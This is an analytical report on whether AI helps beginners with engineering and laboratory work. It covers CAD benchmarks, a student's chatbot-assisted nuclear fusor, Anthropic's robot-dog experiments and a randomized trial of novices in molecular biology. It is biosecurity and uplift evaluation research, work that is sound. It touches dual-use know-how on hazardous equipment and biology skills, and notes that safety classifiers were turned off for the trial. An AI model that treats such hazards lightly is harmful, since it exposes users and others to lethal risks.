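To design a mechanical part, a language model usually writes a short program that builds the shape in computer-aided design (CAD) software. Engineers value such programs because changing one number, such as the diameter of a hole, adjusts the rest of the part. But a part can look right on screen even if its program would produce the wrong shape at any other size.

*CADEngBench*, by Singh and Dubey, tested AI models on 40 computer-aided design tasks. It checked whether each program produced a valid solid, whether the shape was right, whether it stayed correct when its dimensions were changed, and whether it satisfied the relevant physical formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of five models, passing 22 of the 40 tasks. CADCoder, a specialised model, produced a valid solid in 39 tasks, but only two of its designs stayed correct when the dimensions were changed,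 and only one passed overall.

A larger benchmark of the same name, *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), followed in August. It gave eight models descriptions and pictures of 300 parts and allowed each model one attempt per part. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 432 of those (18% of all attempts) also met the written requirements.

Appearance is a poor guide to whether a design is correct. In one case, a model designed a part with a flange, a flat rim with bolt holes. One number in the program was supposed to set the flange's radius, but it also moved the circle of bolt holes and the base of a cone. When the researchers reduced the radius to its minimum, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the correct part. Anyone who looked at the part only at its original size could have missed the error.

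The models were much better at modifying a working part than at designing a new one. When Singh and colleagues compared the two tasks for the same part and model, only the edit succeeded in 1,071 cases, and only the new design succeeded in 231. Someone who can download a working design and ask a model to modify it is therefore more likely to succeed than someone who starts from scratch. Getting parts to work together was harder. The best model correctly identified how two parts join and how they can move in 19 of 120 cases.

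These models were also some way behind the best available by late 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, up from 83.3% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In BenchCAD, a model sees pictures of a part and writes a program to recreate it. This is easier than designing a part, since the pictures already show the shape. But such a high score makes it unlikely that writing the CAD program will remain the difficult step for long.

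### Why the scores can't be compared

| Benchmark | Date of results | AI system | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWE-Bench | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.15% | Schematics that are correct overall |
| EDA Bench | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 with web search | 4.58% | Average partial credit for recreated boards, with more weight on harder ones |
| Cua-Bench | June 2026 | An agent operating KiCad on screen | 16% | Schematic tasks completed |
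| EEBench | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 69.3% | A mix of circuit performance and component cost |
| CADEngBench (40 tasks) | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | Parts that pass every level of checks |
| CADEngBench (300 parts) | August 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | New parts that meet their written requirements |
| BenchCAD | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | Recreating parts from pictures |

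The circuit design scores in the table rise from 8% to 69% in six months, probably partly because the models improved quickly over that period. But the scores come from benchmarks that differ in their grading and in the tools and information they provide. HWE-Bench counts a design with one serious error as a failure, for example, while EEBench also rewards cheap components. Separating progress from differences between the benchmarks would require running the same model on all of them.

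Other engineering benchmarks don't test whether an AI can create a new design that works. *PCB-Bench* includes about 3,700 text questions on subjects such as placement and routing, so a model can do well by knowing the theory. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), from Navers Lab and Einsia.AI, agents start with a working design and try to improve it, for instance by making a tower lighter without weakening it.

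In Frontier-Eng, the chance that a new attempt would beat the best one so far was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts already made, so the hundredth attempt was about a tenth as likely to do so as the tenth. Later improvements were also smaller. An agent that can try a thousand designs overnight will therefore make most of its progress early, at least when it can test each design in software. The pattern may not hold for someone who has yet to find a first design that works.

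### Can someone who can't specify a part get one designed?

Most of these tests begin with a clear description of what the AI should produce, which beginners may not be able to write. Singh and Dubey found that models passed 20 of 60 attempts with detailed prompts but only 1 of 60 with the vaguest ones.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it may exaggerate the problem for some users. If a prompt leaves out the width of a bracket, the model has to guess, and the result will probably differ from the part the researchers had in mind. A person who just wanted a bracket might still have been happy with it. But if the part has to fit a particular machine or withstand a particular load, a wrong guess makes it useless, and the user may not notice until it breaks. Even with detailed prompts, two-thirds of attempts failed.

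One remedy is for the model to ask the user about missing details. In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system called ProCAD that uses two models. The first looks for gaps and contradictions in a request, questions the user, and passes the corrected description to the second, which writes the CAD program. They tested ProCAD on 2,469 requests, after removing a dimension or adding a conflicting one in roughly half of them. Another language model played the user.

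Asking questions helped even without special training. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked directly from the request, 14.6% of its programs produced no valid part. With one copy of the model asking questions and another writing the program, this failure rate fell to 4.8%, and the average error in shape fell by about 60%. Yuan and colleagues' pair of small, specially trained models had a failure rate of 0.9%.

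They then repeated the test with people, using 100 parts. Human experts rated how well each model's questions cleared up the request, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.79 for ProCAD. This suggests that more capable models are better at getting the details a user has left out.

However, the people in this test could see the complete description and a picture of the part. Yuan and colleagues assumed that users can answer any clear question correctly. They argue that people often find it hard to list every dimension of a complex part but easy to supply a few when asked. That is plausible for an engineer who forgot to mention a hole's diameter, but a beginner may never have known what it should be.

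Whether a model's questions help a beginner probably depends on what information is missing. Someone who wants a shelf bracket can measure the shelf and say what will stand on it, but may not know how thick the metal should be. A model that can do research-level physics calculations can work out the thickness from those answers, so the beginner needs to know only what the part is for.

This becomes harder when the user can't describe the conditions the part will face. A beginner building a vacuum system may not know how much leakage it can tolerate or which materials release gas. The model could suggest typical values, but the beginner would have trouble telling whether they suit this system.

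OpenAI says Astra fills in routine details from context, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. This is the right behavior for closing the gap Singh and Dubey measured. The newer models probably narrow it for everyday parts, but OpenAI's claim is about tasks in general, and Yuan and colleagues tested much older models. A convincing test would give beginners a practical problem to describe in their own words, then manufacture the parts and check whether they work.

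### A rocket engine designed by software

Engineers can also build the missing knowledge into the design software. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, wrote a program called Noyron that contains physical formulas, design rules and the limits of manufacturing methods. The user enters requirements such as thrust, and the program generates the geometry of a complete rocket engine. Unlike a language model, Noyron applies rules that its engineers wrote, so its results depend on how good those rules are.

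In June 2024 LEAP 71 announced the first successful firing of an engine designed by Noyron. The German company AMCM had 3D-printed the engine in copper, and the firing took place at the British test company Airborne Engineering. The engine produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to support roughly half a tonne. LEAP 71 said that going from the final specification to manufacturing took less than two weeks.

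The firing is stronger evidence than any of the CAD benchmarks, because a real engine had to withstand heat and pressure that a simulation might have got wrong. It also shows that a few requirements can be enough to produce a working design when specialists have already put the rest of the specification into Noyron. A beginner with access to such a program would need to know much less about designing engines. But LEAP 71 also relied on an industrial metal printer and on a professional test site with people who knew how to fire an engine safely.

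## The student who built a fusor with a chatbot's help

In August 2024, Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student, announced on X that he had built a nuclear fusor in a bedroom with "zero hardware experience". He gave much of the credit to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. LEAP 71 had professionals on hand to fire its engine safely, whereas Nazoordeen switched on his fusor in the bedroom. The story spread widely, partly because it suggested that a chatbot could now guide a complete beginner through building dangerous equipment.

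### What a fusor is

A fusor makes atomic nuclei fuse by accelerating them with an electric field. The television pioneer Philo Farnsworth developed it in the 1960s. It has a vacuum chamber containing a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. High voltage strips electrons from the deuterium atoms, turning the gas into plasma, a glowing cloud of charged particles. The field pulls the nuclei towards the centre, where a few collide hard enough to fuse. About half of these fusions release a neutron.

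Fusors can't produce net energy, because nearly all the nuclei scatter or hit metal instead of fusing. Gibson (2026) reports in *First in fusion*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that a Texas schoolboy's fusor produced between 150,000 and 220,000 neutrons per second. Fusion at this rate releases only about 0.2 millionths of a watt, and a 10-watt light bulb uses about 50 million times as much.

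For the same reason, a fusor is not a bomb. A bomb needs a reaction that sustains itself, but the gas in a fusor is far too thin for that, and fusion stops as soon as someone turns off the power.

A fusor can kill the person who builds it. In *To would-be fusor builders*, Richard Hull, who in 1999 became the first amateur to achieve fusion with one, warns that a shock from a fully powered fusor is fatal. He also lists the dangers of X-rays, neutrons, imploding glass and leaks of explosive gas. The radiation risk depends on the machine. Gibson reports that the Texas fusor gives off no dangerous radiation, though its high voltage could injure someone. Hull tells readers who are not trained professionals not to build a fusor.

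### Plasma in August, a claim of fusion in January

The journalist Ashlee Vance went to see the first device a couple of days after Nazoordeen's post and published an account, *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor*, in Core Memory in January 2025. Nazoordeen, on summer break from the University of Waterloo in Canada, was living with friends in San Francisco. He had given himself a week to build the fusor. It took four weeks and about $2,000, according to Orwig's *A 20 year-old built a nuclear fusion prototype in his home*.

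He spent much of that time looking for parts and tracing faults. 80 Level's *Math Student Built Nuclear Fusion Reactor With AI Help* reports that he took a week to track down a leak in the vacuum system. He also ordered several high-voltage parts that didn't work, then phoned local shops until he found a working part.

Vance watched the finished device run, and it produced plasma but not fusion. Orwig calls it a prototype that couldn't achieve fusion, and TechSpot notes that it emitted no neutrons. Nazoordeen later agreed, writing in a post quoted in TweakTown's *This man just achieved nuclear fusion on his kitchen bench* that the first device was "nowhere near capable" of fusion. Yet the programme for his October 2024 talk, *From Science Fiction to Garage Science*, advertised lessons from "achieving fusion" months before he built a device that might have done so.

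He built that second device in about mid-January 2025 and showed it during a 36-hour livestream. After weeks of collecting parts, he assembled it in less than two days with help from two friends. It cost about $3,000 in total. This time he used deuterium and a bubble detector, a small tube in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. He reported that the machine had achieved fusion.

TweakTown's headline presents this as fact. Zafar, in *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home In $3,000*, is more careful, and Vance writes only that Nazoordeen "tried to offer up some proof". None of them reports that an outside expert measured the neutrons or that other fusor builders accepted the result.

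An outside check matters because builders can easily be wrong about whether they have achieved fusion. The glow doesn't prove it, since plasma glows whether or not nuclei fuse. Bubble detectors can also mislead. When Chaudhry presented bubble readings in *Neutron Club Application* to fusor.net, the main online community of amateur builders, another member pointed out that heat from the chamber can create false bubbles. The community eventually accepted Chaudhry's fusor. In *There be neutrons!*, Hull describes about 36 hours of work on one of his own machines, with many controls to make sure he was not deceiving himself.

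Some of these controls are simple. Jackson Oswalt, who built a fusor at 12, moved his detector in and out during a run to show that the signal came from the machine, according to Hackaday's *12 year old builds successful fusor at home* (2019).

Fusor.net keeps separate lists for people who have made plasma and people who have proved fusion. To join the second list, builders have to publish photographs and full data, and answer questions from people who have done it before. Nazoordeen's claim to have achieved fusion may well be true, since many amateurs have done so with home-built machines. But the public evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for his plasma.

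### Where his help came from

Nazoordeen used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work through component datasheets, find faults, check whether steps were safe and explain instructions he didn't understand. For the second device he also used OpenAI's o1 pro, which he found better for complicated wiring and assembly.

Nazoordeen also had a lot of human help. A friend, Olivia Li, told him about fusor.net. She had built a fusor in her New York apartment the year before, according to TechSpot, and had published a write-up. He contacted dozens of people who had tried to build one, and they gave him advice and warnings. He took taxis to see experts in person, and he asked friends, roommates and engineers at his university for help. After he posted about the project, an assistant professor of nuclear engineering offered advice.

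For the second device, he passed some of this human help on to Claude as forum pages, email threads and transcripts of his calls. Claude could then search and explain what experienced builders had told him on the phone, which might otherwise never have been written down. Claude was very useful here, but it would have had less to work with if the hobbyists had not answered his questions.

He also had experience building things. Earlier that summer he had helped a designer build solar-powered A-frame houses. "Everything I learned there ended up being directly used with the fusor," he told Vance. He had worked on commercial-sized greenhouses too.

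"Zero hardware experience" is therefore wrong if it means that he had never built anything. It is more accurate for electronics, because Orwig reports that he had never worked on an electrical project. He was new to high voltage and vacuum systems, but he already knew how to use tools, find suppliers and finish a physical project. By January he was no longer new to fusors, since he had built one five months earlier.

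Carlos Paz-Soldan, a professor of applied physics at Columbia University who was not involved, told Orwig that an average student would not have managed even the first device.

### How other amateurs did it

By early 2024, the fusor.net list that Hull maintains credited more than 100 people with fusion, some of them in school or university teams. At least 16 achieved it while still at school. Nearly all of them joined the list before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

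The people on the list had varied backgrounds. Mark Suppes became the 38th in 2010, according to MPR News' *Do-it-yourself reactor* (2010). He was a web designer for the fashion house Gucci and spent $40,000 on his fusor, as Fox News' *Gucci Designer Builds Nuclear Reactor in Brooklyn Warehouse* (2015) reports. Hull estimated that a skilled and well-equipped amateur might spend less than $500, while a beginner would need about $5,000 to pay for other people's knowledge and time. A chatbot that explains wiring and vacuum systems can replace some of the advice a beginner would otherwise buy, but it can't do the welding.

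The younger builders are a useful comparison because they also started with little training.

| Builder | Time taken | Setting | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie Edwards, 13 | About 4 months | School laboratory | Fusion | fusor.net |
| Jackson Oswalt, 12 | 1 to 2 years | Family playroom | Fusion | fusor.net |
| Cesare Mencarini, 17 | 18 months | Sixth-form college | Plasma | Shown at a science festival |
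| Aidan McMillan, 12 when verified | 4 years | Supervised workshop | Fusion | Two specialists |
| Nazoordeen, first device | 4 weeks | Bedroom | Plasma | A journalist saw it run |
| Nazoordeen, second device | Under 2 days, after weeks of collecting parts | Home | Fusion claimed | None reported |

World Nuclear News' *British boy builds fusion reactor* covered Edwards's announcement in March 2014. Hull's list dates his admission to June 2015, so press coverage can come more than a year before hobbyists accept a claim. Oswalt's confirmation was much quicker; Guinness World Records' *Youngest person to achieve nuclear fusion (male)* reports that fusor.net verified his result two weeks after the run.

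McMillan, the Texas schoolboy, started at age eight. Neither of his parents has a scientific background, and his mother remembers he had to look up every word of some of the texts he read. He built the fusor under adult supervision in a workshop for teenagers that his parents had founded. Robert Dwyer, a Los Alamos researcher who had built a fusor as a teenager, helped verify it. Carl Willis, a nuclear engineering professor, travelled to Dallas with a specialised neutron detector while Dwyer watched remotely. They also checked that McMillan understood the precautions, and Dwyer looked for exposed wires and poor insulation.

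Mencarini's device is the closest match to Nazoordeen's first one because, as Red Hot Cyber notes, it also produced plasma but not fusion. His teachers worried that it would be dangerous, but he says in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Teenager’s school project achieves plasma* (2024) that they agreed to the project after full risk assessments.

### What the AI changed

Schoolchildren were already building fusors when the only guidance came from web pages, books and other people, so AI did not make amateur fusors feasible. It is harder to say whether Nazoordeen could have built his without Claude. He had good instructions and dozens of experienced people to ask, so he might have succeeded anyway, perhaps after more reading.

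AI may well have saved Nazoordeen a lot of time, but the dates of these projects aren't enough to tell how much. Nazoordeen reached plasma in four weeks, while Mencarini needed 18 months. But Mencarini was also studying for his exams and had to convince his college, so these figures are a poor measure of the hours each of them worked. Nazoordeen claimed fusion in mid-January, nearly six months after he started in late July. Edwards, who didn't use a chatbot, claimed it about four months after he started building. However, Edwards had a grant and a laboratory, while Nazoordeen had university work and a postal strike that delayed his parts.

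AI alone also probably doesn't explain how quickly he assembled the second device, because he had already made many of the mistakes and had two friends working with him.

AI may have mattered more for his confidence. An assistant that answers at any hour makes it easier to start a project and to keep going after a part fails. That could increase the number of people who try, which the first section's invented example didn't account for. Still, Nazoordeen seems to have needed little encouragement. When hobbyists told him that the machine could kill him, he became more excited. Li wrote that many people had told her they wanted to build a fusor, but he was the only one who did. Presumably most of the others could have used the same chatbots. Hull lists determination first among a builder's needs, ahead of skills and money.

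Claude's help both raised and lowered the risk. Nazoordeen told Orwig that he would ask Claude whether he should do something foolish with an electrical socket, and it would answer "absolutely not". He and his friends stood back and used a stick to check that the first device was grounded. People who die from home-made high-voltage equipment often lack this kind of advice.

He then built a machine that he called "an order of magnitude more lethal". He knew that its radiation could cause cancer and that builders use lead shielding, but he had none, so he started the machine and ran to his room. A chatbot can make each step safer and still leave the builder in more danger overall if its help leads them to a more dangerous project. The chatbot also depends on what the user describes or photographs, whereas Dwyer could look for hazards that McMillan had not thought to mention.

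### A warning, or an ordinary hobby project

One reason to take the case as a warning is that a student with no electrical experience had a potentially lethal machine running in a shared house within a month. Mencarini's college could have refused, and McMillan had adults present, but nobody had to approve Nazoordeen's project. Vance reports that Claude was reluctant to help at first but later gave detailed guidance, including on safety. A company that offers such a service has to judge, without seeing the workshop, what a user intends and can handle.

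On the other reading, he did what hobbyists have done since 1999, but with a better way to search their advice. The instructions were public, and the fusor mainly endangered him and the people in the house. He also asked strangers for help and broadcast the result, which someone building a weapon in secret could not safely do.

The second reading better explains what became possible. A fusor is a poor test of whether AI lets more people build dangerous equipment in general, because many amateurs had already solved its problems and were willing to explain how. The warning is more convincing when applied to supervision. Beginners who once had to find a mentor or join a workshop might now rely on a chatbot, and lose the person who would have stopped them from switching on an unshielded machine. Nazoordeen did find mentors, however, so his case is only weak evidence that chatbots are replacing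 supervision.

The case doesn't show how much the chatbot helped, because nobody knows how the student would have done without it, given the same forum, friends and budget. The other builders in the table can't serve as a control group, since they differed from him in age, money and free time.

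## Controlled experiments on beginners using AI for hands-on work

We can't observe how Nazoordeen's summer would have gone without Claude, but a randomized trial can compare groups of beginners working with and without AI. The best such experiments on hands-on work come from robotics and laboratory biology. The beginners in them didn't build machines, so applying the results to dangerous equipment takes some argument.

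### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), none of them had much experience with robots, though a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team had written, and finally with nobody steering.

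The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously, but by the end of the day the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Most of the advantage for the team with Claude came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organizers eventually gave them a hint, and without it the gap between the teams would probably have been larger.

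Once connected, the team without Claude was faster at writing the control program and tracking the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It had a position tracker that worked except for flipped coordinates, but switched to a different approach, which failed, before returning to fix the error. Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the software.

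If they were right, Claude helped people get further with a machine they understood less well, which would be worrying with dangerous equipment. The Claude team also caused the day's only near-accident. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off. Anthropic blames human arithmetic, not Claude, but getting a machine moving sooner also means earlier exposure to its hazards.

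The experiment compared only two teams, so nobody can separate the effect of Claude from the effect of who was on each team. All eight people used Claude every day at work, so the half who worked without it had just lost a familiar tool. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people who are less used to AI.

### The same tasks without the people

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 alone before the 2025 experiment, and that model got stuck connecting to the robot.

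| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The comparison leaves out two jobs that needed a person: using the manufacturer's controller and driving the robot to the ball with the finished control program.

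The model still failed at the final task. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. A person steering by hand sees the ball drift and corrects for it, but the model made these corrections badly. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that completed the task, which showed that it was possible.

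No beginner took part in this second phase, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it does suggest that uplift studies can go out of date. In 2025 the team did the work, and the question was how much Claude helped. By June 2026 the person's part in most of the tasks needed almost no knowledge of robots, so a complete beginner could presumably have got just as far. However, the researchers had already divided the project into steps they knew were possible, and a beginner would have to do that alone or ask the model to do it.

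The evidence is also limited. Ilie and colleagues ran only three trials, all on one kind of robot, and even a model that failed a third of the time would have about a 30% chance of succeeding in all three. The researchers work for the company that makes the model. Someone else had already designed, built and tested the robot, so the experiment covers only programming and connecting it, which is a small part of a hardware project.

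### Repairing circuits with a chatbot

Fixing electronics is closer to building equipment, but the evidence is weaker. No published trial seems to have compared beginners building or repairing circuits with and without AI. *CircuTutor* (2026) describes a controlled study of an AI tutor with 30 students, but the study measured what they learned from circuit problems, not whether they could make a circuit work.

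In *Chat Debugging*, Hu and Ash (2026) studied students repairing real circuits. In a 30-minute exam at Oklahoma State University, third-year engineering students had to find a fault that staff had planted. They could use a chatbot if they handed over the conversation afterwards, and Hu and Ash analysed 17 of these conversations from 2025.

The chatbots generally included the true cause among their first suggestions, but that wasn't always enough. One student got a list of four possible causes, the last of which was correct, but stayed convinced the problem was in the connections and ran out of time. Someone with more experience might have known which suggestion to test first.

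Nearly all the chatbots' factual errors came after students uploaded photographs. In one case, ChatGPT wrongly diagnosed, with 99% confidence, that the student had connected the wrong pins of a chip. The fault was in the settings of the measuring instrument. After a second photograph, ChatGPT made three more false statements about the board.

The study can't show whether the chatbots helped overall, because students chose whether to use AI and Hu and Ash don't compare the repair rates of those who did and those who didn't. The students also had two years of engineering education, yet some had to ask the chatbot what a working circuit should do. A true novice would be even less able to challenge a confident wrong answer.

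Ash and Hu (2026), in *WIP*, followed one fourth-year student who used GPT-4o, an older model, for his own projects. When software failed, he pasted in the error message, and the first suggested fix usually worked. Hardware faults took much longer, because he had to test a list of possible causes one at a time and report back. He never solved one of them, a failed connection to a small computer, because he had no spare cable or second machine to help him isolate the cause.

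### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The largest hands-on trial took place in biology. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying biological sciences.

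The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to demonstrate five standard laboratory skills: pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no procedures or instrument training, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

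Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous biological requests, were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Participants worked alone. They could read online forums but not post, and they couldn't email or message anyone, whereas Nazoordeen got much of his help from people.

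| Skill | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core skills** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the rates for single skills. Before the trial began, the researchers chose the last row as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group demonstrated all three core skills, compared with five in the internet group.

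### How to read a risk ratio of 0.79

The risk ratio compares the two success rates:

(4 ÷ 77) / (5 ÷ 76) = 0.052 / 0.066 = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. Taken at face value, 0.79 means that people with AI were 21% less likely to finish, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the data are reasonably compatible with any value in that range. If the true completion rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

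The interval is wide because only nine people finished. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the reported result would have been that AI helped slightly. The difference was not significant, but that does not show that AI had no effect.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it would miss a real doubling almost two times out of three. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take roughly 350 people in each group.

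The results also bear on the first section's invented example, which multiplied the chances of success at each stage to get the chance of finishing. Active Site uses the same reasoning to explain the low completion rate. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after succeeding with the cells. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, about 2% would have demonstrated all the core skills. The actual figure was three times as high, presumably because some people were better at laboratory work, or more persistent, than others. The numbers are small, but this kind of link between stages makes simple multiplication underestimate the chance of finishing.

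### Signs of a smaller benefit

Because the main comparison could detect only a large effect, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five skills in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on the skills are related, so the many successes at the easier skills help to estimate the effect on the harder ones. It also accounts for differences in ability between participants.

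By this estimate, AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical such task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on the tasks being similar enough to pool. It is best treated as an informed guess that AI gave a modest benefit, and as fairly good evidence against a very large one.

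The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference among all participants falls just short of significance. The researchers tested several skills without adjusting for the number of tests, so a single result near the significance threshold could be due to chance.

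The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts with more people on a task tends to stay ahead at each later step without any further help. The lead does suggest that AI made it easier to begin. A novice who gets further in eight weeks might also finish in sixteen, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

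### Where the AI's help fell short

In the trial, AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. It seems to have helped less with planning, even though the knowledge needed for planning is explicit. To assemble the DNA, people had to work out which pieces and materials to use, and the models often gave wrong answers about this. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

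In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations with the models. They conclude that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including on choices that the 2025 models got wrong.

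The trial is less reassuring about the present because the novices failed partly from bad advice, which developers can fix and seem to be fixing. Better models would change little if the novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, which tests whether agents can interpret raw experimental data. It tests models without novices, so it can't show how much a model's improvement would help a novice at the bench.

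Other obstacles may be harder to remove. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. It is unclear whether that held them back, since neither uploading more images nor using AI more predicted success with the cells.

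During the trial, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Much larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect when novices worked only on computers. Ten people without a science background answered difficult biology questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer design and coding tasks, with or without AI. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

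AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes 1, the value that would mean AI made no difference.

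Both studies used much the same models from 2025, so progress in AI can't explain why this result is so much stronger than Active Site's. An obvious explanation is that answering a question is easier than carrying out the answer. The low starting point also matters, because even with AI the novices got about five answers in six wrong. A project that needs several such answers to all be right would usually fail before lab work began. A large relative gain on single questions can therefore come with little gain in finished work.

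AI brought no benefit in only one task set, where Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with it. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped. If so, AI will add less for devices that already have good public instructions, as the fusor did. This result is only suggestive, because a mistake in the task prompt and some refusals by the models also affected the task set.

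On several tests, the best model working alone did better than novices who could consult several models. In one molecular biology test, the model scored 49% and the assisted novices scored 25%. Some novices apparently rejected the models' correct answers or failed to elicit them. The robot experiment had a similar result a year later, when a newer Claude working alone easily beat a team with an older Claude.

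AI made novices more confident, but that confidence was only partly justified. When novices with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. This is an improvement, but a builder who is certain that a capacitor is discharged needs to be right far more often. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

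The small Los Alamos pilot described in the first section is closer to Active Site's trial because its participants did real laboratory work. It was too small for its success rates to show much, but its organizers' observations are more useful. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use audio and video, participants repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. A text-based model with a research mode seemed to solve this, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that small studies should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people, because such studies have little chance of measuring how much it does so.

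### What forecasters had expected

Before Active Site's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median predictions for the share of each group that would demonstrate all three core skills. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

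| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77), including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely, but large enough to show that these forecasts were too high. If 27% of the AI group had succeeded, about 21 people would have finished, but only four did.

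The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was at first. But the virologists also predicted the smallest benefit from AI. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With 17 virologists this may be chance, but it suggests that forecasts of what beginners can do should be judged separately from forecasts of how much AI helps them.

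After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 prediction now looks low because newer models give better advice on one of the steps that stopped most people.

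### From biology to building equipment

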